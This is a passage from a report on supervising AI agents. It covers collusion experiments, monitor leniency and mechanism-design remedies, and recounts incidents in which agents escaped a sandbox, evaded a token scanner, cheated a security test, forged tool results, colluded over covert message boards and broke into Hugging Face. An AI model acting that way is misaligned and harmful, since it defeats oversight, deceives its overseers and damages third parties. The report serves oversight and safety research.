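The remedy is to put the agent's record into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. This takes more computation, because the model has to process the record again, whereas a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse earlier processing. A developer who wants a lightweight supervisor may therefore be tempted to use the follow-up question. A new conversation also doesn't remove errors that the supervisor shares with the agent. A copy of the coder's model may judge the script without any special leniency and still make the coder's mistake of believing that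 the records are test entries.

The tests covered short tasks, and Khullar and colleagues don't know how large the bias would be over a long run or for extreme misconduct. Their result shows that a supervisor can protect copies of itself without planning to. A lenient verdict is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor planned to protect a copy, and ruling out such a plan wouldn't show that the supervisor is reliable.

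### Collusion

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, describe collusion as undesired cooperation. It can involve secret messages, but it can also arise without communication if each agent learns that the others will respond favourably. Collusion is hard to identify because agents built on the same model may act alike without coordinating.

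Most experiments look for collusion among working agents, which is a different matter from collusion between an agent and its supervisor. *Position: Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* belongs to the first kind. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a game in which two copies of a small reasoning model set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. The score for collusion is the profit gain,

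Δ = (π − π*ᴺ*) / (π*ᴹ* − π*ᴺ*),

where π is the average profit per firm, π*ᴺ* the profit under full competition and π*ᴹ* the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. The table gives averages over 20 runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the profit gain.

| Condition | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full competition (calculated) | $1.47 | 0 |
| Monopoly (calculated) | $1.93 | 1 |
| Told to maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
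| Also told that their behaviour is monitored | $1.62 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| Also told that their thoughts are monitored | $1.72 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| Also told that both are monitored | $1.57 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
| Told to maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |
| Fined by a "Warden" running on the same model | $1.64 | 0.39 ± 0.22 |

Telling the agents that someone was monitoring their behaviour reduced the profit gain by about a third, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers call the effect marginal. Telling the agents that someone was reading their thoughts had no visible effect. The agents were only warned, and no monitor acted on what they did.

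The Warden's interventions hardly helped, and its fines came to a few percent of profits. A small model may be bad at recognising or punishing collusion, so this result doesn't show that the Warden colluded with the firms. By contrast, Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty for pricing above the market average increased. The agents in that simulation learned from every penalty, whereas a language model doesn't necessarily change its strategy after reading about a fine in its prompt.

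Customers paid almost the monopoly price even when the agents were instructed to avoid collusion. Low profits make the instruction look effective, but they arose because the agents priced so badly that the firms lost sales. When the same task was stated in mathematical symbols, the agents charged $2.83, well above the monopoly price. Some of the high prices in the other conditions may therefore also be due to poor calculation.

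The researchers also changed the agents' activations directly to make them more or less collusive. The profit gain ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but a model that read the agents' reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. None of seven judge models tracked the change. A supervisor would have had to look at the firms' prices to detect the collusion. However, the result doesn't show that agents' reasoning would stop reflecting their behaviour without this kind of intervention.

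Collusion between a supervisor and an agent is more plausible if both gain from it. If the retailer chooses its supervisor by how many jobs the team finishes, the retailer will favour one that approves doubtful scripts. The coder and the supervisor could collude in this way without communicating about it.

### Misuse by the operator

A supervisor can also fail other people while doing exactly what its operator wants. In Apollo Research's test, GPT-5.5 gave the agent that altered live data a score high enough to stop it at a threshold of 6. A manager could have let the agent continue by raising the threshold to 8, without changing any model.

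The operator can also misuse the supervisor's powers. If the supervisor reads every message, the operator could use it to look for employees' complaints. If it can hold messages, the operator could use it to block an agent's finding that the company has overcharged its customers. The supervisor might still pass every accuracy test, because these tests measure how well it applies the operator's rules.

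Idowu and colleagues recommend separating the people who improve the agents' performance from those who set the detection thresholds. People may still be tempted to lower standards, but at least two of them then have to agree to lower them.

### Who guards the guardians?

If the retailer adds a second supervisor to check the first, that one needs checking too. In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed solving this regress by having the monitors check one another in a circle. In the retailer's case, the first supervisor would check the coder, the second would check the first, and the coder would check the second. But this gives the coder indirect power over its own supervisor, and the three could agree to overlook one another's failures.

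*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) shows that such deals can make monitoring impossible when rewards and punishments have an upper limit. The paper assumes that guardians have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can strike a bargain to avoid a punishment. An AI supervisor may not fit these assumptions, and ordinary code certainly doesn't. For example, a program that counts deletions has nothing to gain from a bargain, although the person who maintains it might.

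*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) presents a way to stop the regress without adding another guard. The 2010 version begins with Ann, a restaurant owner who pays Bob to check the money in the till against the day's bills. If she pays him a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without looking. A flat wage removes his reason to lie but gives him no reason to look.

To solve this, Ann sometimes takes money from the till without telling Bob. On those days she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other days only if he reports none. Bob can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

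Rahman works out the payments with a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ and to shirk otherwise. Robinson, who doesn't know the order, receives 1/μ if he correctly reports work, 1/(1 − μ) if he correctly reports shirking, and nothing if he is wrong. Watching Friday costs Robinson effort worth 1. The value to Robinson of each choice is:

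- If he watches and reports truthfully, he expects μ × 1/μ + (1 − μ) × 1/(1 − μ) = 2.
- If he rests and always reports work, he saves 1 and expects μ × 1/μ = 1, which also makes 2.
- If he rests and always reports shirking, he saves 1 and expects (1 − μ) × 1/(1 − μ) = 1, again a total of 2.

Robinson therefore gains nothing by resting, and if the owner raises both payments slightly, watching becomes strictly better. If the owner tells Friday to shirk on one day in ten, Robinson earns about $1.11 for correctly reporting work and $10 for correctly reporting shirking. If Friday is told to shirk on only one day in a thousand, the payment for correctly reporting shirking rises to $1,000. Less frequent testing wastes less of Friday's labour but requires much larger rewards.

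Robinson might also depart from his instructions in ways that no test reveals. Rahman argues that the owner only has to discourage departures that change the reports. If a different way of monitoring produces the same pattern of reports whatever Friday does, it detects Friday's shirking just as well. Robinson may then prefer another undetectable variation, but that one works too, and he has a limited number of options, so he must eventually run out of variations he prefers.

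This arrangement depends on Friday keeping the order secret from Robinson. If Friday tells him, Robinson can earn his payment without watching. Rahman acknowledges that his contracts are vulnerable to collusion.

### Planting faults for an AI supervisor

Airports use a similar test when they add images of bombs to the screens that baggage inspectors watch, and online platforms mix pictures of known quality into the ones workers check. The retailer could plant a script that deletes real customers and see whether its supervisor stops it. A separate lock should prevent the script from running even if the supervisor approves it. It is also better to plant the script without involving the coder, so that the coder has no secret to pass on.

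Bob counts the money because his wage depends on the answer. An AI supervisor has no wage, so the planted scripts mainly help the retailer measure its miss rate and decide when to replace it. If the supervisor catches 30 out of 30 planted scripts, its miss rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence). It would have to catch about 300 in a row to bring that upper limit down to 1%.

If a supervisor can recognise planted faults, testing it with them is a poor measure of how well it catches real ones. Suppose a supervisor recognises 90% of the planted scripts and flags every one of those, but misses 40% of all other faulty scripts, including real ones. Its measured miss rate will be 0.1 × 40% = 4%, a tenth of the true rate. This can happen without deceit if the planted faults are cruder than real ones or all come from the same account. The retailer can check by giving another copy of the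 supervisor's model a mixture of planted and real faults and asking it to sort them. If the copy does much better than chance, the planted faults are too easy to recognise.

In Khullar and colleagues' results, a model rating another model's fixes had an AUROC of 0.99, even in layouts that presented the fixes as its own. The AUROC fell, to 0.89 and 0.92, only when the fixes really were its own. A fixed collection of faults written by people or other models would therefore have missed the model's leniency toward its own work. If the supervisor runs on the coder's model, the test should include faults written by that model, shown in the same layout as in real use.

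Planted faults also can't reveal a problem nobody has thought of. If the retailer has a language model write them, the model may leave out the same kinds of fault that the supervisor fails to notice. Checking a random sample of the ordinary steps that the supervisor approved can find some of these faults, if the checker has better information than the supervisor had.

### What the other remedies cost

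Idowu and colleagues' paper collects measures people use against collusion, such as audits and the rotation of officials, and proposes counterparts for AI systems. The paper is conceptual, so most of its proposals still need testing on agents. The table compares several of them with other safeguards.

| Remedy | What it helps against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code for hard limits | Misleading text, leniency and collusion | Someone has to foresee each limit, and legitimate exceptions get blocked |
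| A supervisor from a different model family | Shared errors and leniency | It needs its own tests and thresholds, and another company may receive the data |
| Narrow inputs | Misleading text and secret messages | The supervisor loses context |
| No shared reward | Collusion | The supervisor has less reason to let useful work continue |
| Rotating supervisors | Collusion and the blind spots of a single supervisor | Every supervisor in the rotation needs testing |
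| Tamper-evident logs | Misuse by the operator and later cover-ups | Storage, privacy and the time to read them |
| A human at the top | Failures that the automated parts all share | Attention, which is scarce |

Ordinary code is the best choice where it applies. A persuasive comment in a script can't change a limit of 100 deletions, and checking the limit takes almost no computation. But a script that deletes the wrong 50 records would still pass.

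Narrowing a supervisor's inputs is a harder choice because it can remove information the supervisor needs. The retailer could give its supervisor only the original request, the script and a count of the affected records, and leave out the coder's explanation. A persuasive but false explanation then couldn't mislead the supervisor. But if the records really were test entries, the supervisor would have no way to find out and would probably block a useful script.

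Once the shared reward is removed, the supervisor needs a different one. A supervisor rewarded for raising alarms will tend to raise too many, like Bob when Ann pays him for mismatches. It makes more sense to reward correct verdicts on a mixture of steps that the developer already knows to be harmful or harmless. The developer then needs new cases for testing, since the supervisor may have learned to recognise the ones used in training.

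Rotation works best against repeated misconduct. Suppose one of three supervisors always misses a certain kind of deletion, the other two always catch it, and the system picks one at random for each step. If the coder attempts that deletion five times, the chance that all five go undetected is (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4%. But the first attempt still has a one in three chance of succeeding, which is too high if a single deletion can do the damage. Having all three supervisors check every deletion would stop it, but would require three checks per deletion instead of one.

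A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. Each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so anyone who alters an old entry also has to recalculate all the codes after it. The operator could do this, so the retailer has to keep a copy of the latest code where the operator can't change it. The log should record changes to thresholds and instructions as well as the agents' steps, or it won't expose the manager who told the supervisor to ignore deletions. The log can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

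Idowu and colleagues also want a person to be able to freeze the whole system or suspend individual agents. One person can review only a small part of what many agents do, so they would mainly handle serious alarms, read random samples and approve changes to the supervisor. That person could misuse the role too. In a two-worker version of Rahman's theory, all the payments pass between the workers and the monitor, so the owner neither gains nor loses by reporting honestly and nobody needs to monitor the owner. The retailer can come close to this by giving control of the supervisor to someone whose pay doesn't depend on whether the clean-up finishes on time.

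## What supervision has done in live use

OpenAI described two cases of live supervision in the summer of 2026. In one, staff noticed an internal model misbehaving, paused it and brought it back under closer supervision. In the other, hundreds of agents attacked another company, and OpenAI did not realise the agents were its own until a week after the attack ended.

### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

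OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting results on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other people had already seen the idea and used it in their own entries.

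In another task, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program rejoin them as it ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. A check on single actions misses this for the same reason that a limit of 100 deletions misses a series of smaller deletions. But the model stated its purpose openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so a monitor that read either could easily have caught the workaround.

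OpenAI paused internal access and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that reads the whole session so far. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. OpenAI gives no figure for how quickly the monitor reacts.

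OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgment seems too lenient in at least one case, where the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. The command did no harm only because it timed out. In another case, the model connected to other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to access some that belonged to other employees.

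OpenAI then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later. This is a good sign, but any circumvention the monitor missed would go unreported, and the replay used the kind of failure that OpenAI had built the safeguards to stop. The arrangement also leaves the final decision to the user, who usually wants the task finished.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence linking its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking a security test called ExploitGym, in which each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

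Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the records at OpenAI's offices. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages on a shared software server. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

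Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked.

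OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had calculated and received full marks. They cheated even though they believed something was reading their transcripts. That belief led them to look for ways to hide the cheating, and in doing so they entered another company's servers.

The agents did little to restrain one another. A few refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data, but over 90% of 533 agents that had been active on the board before the attack joined in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Peer checking works badly when agents share a goal and accept each other's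 permission.

### What OpenAI recorded and what it watched

OpenAI's systems recorded most of what an investigator would need. Wijk and colleagues used the messages stored on the server and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They estimate that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

No person or model was reading the transcripts during the attack. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, and it used them on many of its training runs and a large majority of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The live monitoring came from ordinary security tools, which look for unusual network traffic and account activity.

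| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged notes and reached the internet during training | An internal team observed both | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
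| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software server until it failed | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes they knew of, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new board, reached the internet again and found Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI reports no alert | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed an intruder | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
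| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. IANS, a security research firm, makes a similar diagnosis in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). Both descriptions fit May and June. On 27 June the alert worked and the responders correctly traced its source, but they failed to intervene and let the test run.

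They fit the days of the attack less well. From 8 to 13 July, no supervisor in the sense used in this report was watching the agents, so there was no verdict that could have been wrong or ignored. The incident is therefore poor evidence about how well monitors detect misconduct by agents, but much better evidence that a company can have such monitors and not use them on the runs that need them most. In this case, the company had also removed other safeguards from those runs.

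### Which intervention could have come earlier

The earliest opportunity to act was probably the best. The model that drove the attack was being trained while agents were using the first message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during the run. Acting on the observation in May might therefore have changed what the model learned, as well as closing a gap in the network.

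Stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented some of the damage to the server, though other agents might have found the same routes later. In July the responders repaired the server, which wiped the message board as a side effect. But they treated the problem mainly as a fault in the server. The agents that started on 7 July had the same habits and impossible tasks, and a new board appeared within about a day.

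OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents' reasoning was explicit. One agent that declined to join called the project "clearly infrastructure hacking". However, OpenAI improved its monitoring during the investigation, using what it had learned about such behaviour, so a monitor running in early July might have done worse. OpenAI gives no false alarm rate. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to assess the safeguards, and OpenAI set the limits of their work, as Fortune (2026) also reported. They could examine events from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later.

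An alert also has to lead to action, and the one on 27 June did not. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the default was to let the test continue.

Another safeguard, auto-review, could have acted without waiting for a person. In OpenAI's coding product, a second model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions before they run, and it can block them or ask the user. In preliminary tests on sessions from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. OpenAI also found that its ordinary product instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. That second result concerns what agents attempt, so it doesn't measure how well a supervisor would catch them.

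### When agents alter their own records

Because the agents treated the imagined grader as a threat, they tampered with the evidence that a real supervisor would use. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they checked. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small experiments, and the agents' preparations were visible earlier in the transcripts, so more careful tampering would have been harder to find.

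OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, stating that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. However, Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the monitors use a different record from those transcripts, but neither report explains the difference.

This kind of tampering is another reason to check an agent's results against records it can't edit. In this incident, the agents' written reasoning was more reliable than their tool results, because they described their deceptions openly in it and showed no sign of trying to alter it. Other agents might hide their deceptions or alter their reasoning too.

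### Delay

On 19 July, the security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. If the 30-minute rule had applied to this alert, they would have paused the tests at around 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

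Thirty minutes is still a long time for agents. On 11 July, Hugging Face's credentials appeared on the message board only 26 minutes after secret data was first disclosed from a Hugging Face server. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to reach a conclusion, so a pause could come an hour after detection. That would have been too late to keep the first credentials from spreading, but soon enough to limit the later stages of the attack, when the agents took almost 13 hours to spread from one part of Hugging Face's system to several groups of servers.

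OpenAI is working on software that ends a test if nobody responds to a page, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. It now requires reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of GPT-6 Astra's class, the requirement also covers all other tool use. OpenAI's reports on the incident don't include the number of real cases that the expanded monitoring has caught.

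### Records split between two companies

Neither company had the whole record. Hugging Face had evidence of what an intruder had done on its servers, but not of the intruder's instructions or reasoning. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, but nobody there had connected them with the break-in at Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the break-in to the agents on 20 July, after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also come across the address of OpenAI's software server and the third-party account that held the files.

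If the companies had compared those details, any one of them could have linked the two investigations several days earlier. A supervisor inside OpenAI could at least have recorded which outside services its agents contacted, so that staff could search the list when one of those services reported an attack. This would use almost no computation. It would shorten the time the agents remained free to attack somebody else, though it would not prevent a break-in.

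### What watching costs

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) screened conversations for attempts to obtain dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons, and increased compute use by 23.7%. In January 2026, Anthropic reported an increase of about 1% for its newer version, so the figure of over 20% that people sometimes quote for monitoring by AI is out of date. Much of the reduction came from a cascade that starts with a very small classifier reading the model's activations.

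Neither figure measures the overhead of supervising agents, because the classifiers look for a limited range of dangerous content, while a supervisor may have to compare a long series of actions with the original task. Watcher's reported 3–5% is a closer comparison, though it comes from the product's developer. OpenAI says it has been devoting significantly more computing power to reasoning monitors since the incident, but it gives no percentage in its incident reports.

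Careful review after the event can cost far more. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI in six days on site. That is roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts, although some of the credit went on analysing the message board and repeating earlier work. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents.

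Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that the researchers sometimes took a long time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. For example, when an agent in the incident submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no specific evidence that Sol had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

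### People who watch and people who approve

OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends on staff having time to investigate alerts. If 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 1,000 of them each day, staff will get 20 false alerts a day, which take ten hours to investigate at half an hour each. If staff can't keep up, the rule requires them to pause harmless work, and they will soon be under pressure to raise the alert threshold.

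The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, and a person who rarely runs the process also loses track of its current state. When the machine fails, the situation is likely to be unusual and to need more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also cited studies which found that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

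She concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. The same could apply to a company whose agents misbehave once a month. The person on call on 27 June had the authority to recommend stopping the test, but needed to know well how agents normally behave in a security test to recognise how serious the message board was. Regular drills with planted incidents would give operators some of that practice.

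Anthropic reported in its post on Claude Code's automatic mode that users approved 93% of the coding agent's permission requests. This fits the fatigue that Anthropic describes in the same post, but it doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests are harmless.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a better use of attention, and people who keep intervening also keep some of the skill that Bainbridge worried operators would lose. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions either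 group stopped.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

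- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than a person who clicks "approve". For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. The article doesn't specify how quickly a person must be able to step in, or how many systems one person may oversee.

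These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

Article 14 probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident even if it had been in force. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack. Article 14 probably would not cover the retailer's database job either, since it applies only to high-risk systems.

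### Permissions and monitors

The incident gives some support to limiting what agents can reach rather than using an AI model to watch them. An agent with no route to the internet can't attack Hugging Face, whatever its intentions or explanations. A network rule also blocks an attack before it does harm, needs hardly any computation and applies consistently over time. OpenAI initially denied the affected research environment all outside network access, and it also removed the shared software server from that environment.

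OpenAI had already tested the sandbox and denied the agents direct internet access before the attack. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a service they were allowed to use. Permissions can fail when the software that enforces them has flaws, and capable agents can search that software for weaknesses for days. Some agents also need outside access to do their work, so a network rule that removed it would stop the work.

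Permissions also can't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials for installing software, and the agents used those credentials to build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. A rule that checks only whether an agent may use the server would have allowed every message on the board. A monitor that read the messages would have found agents asking one another for answers.

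Monitors may recognise misuse that no rule describes, but they can also miss it, respond too late or be attacked themselves, as the theft of the sensor credentials shows. For this reason, OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls, so that agents have to defeat all of them.

The two kinds of control can also work together. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found another way out. A blocked connection from an agent that has no reason to access the internet is an excellent trigger for a closer check. Ordinary code can detect it immediately, and a language model can then review what the agent was trying to do. OpenAI's new network protections raise alerts on both failed and successful attempts to get around the limits.

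The retailer could likewise give its executor a database account that can edit customer records but not delete them. The coder's script would then fail, and the supervisor could use the refused command to locate the problem. But the executor could still use that account to overwrite several thousand customers' addresses with blanks. To stop that, the supervisor would have to compare the edits with the retailer's request.
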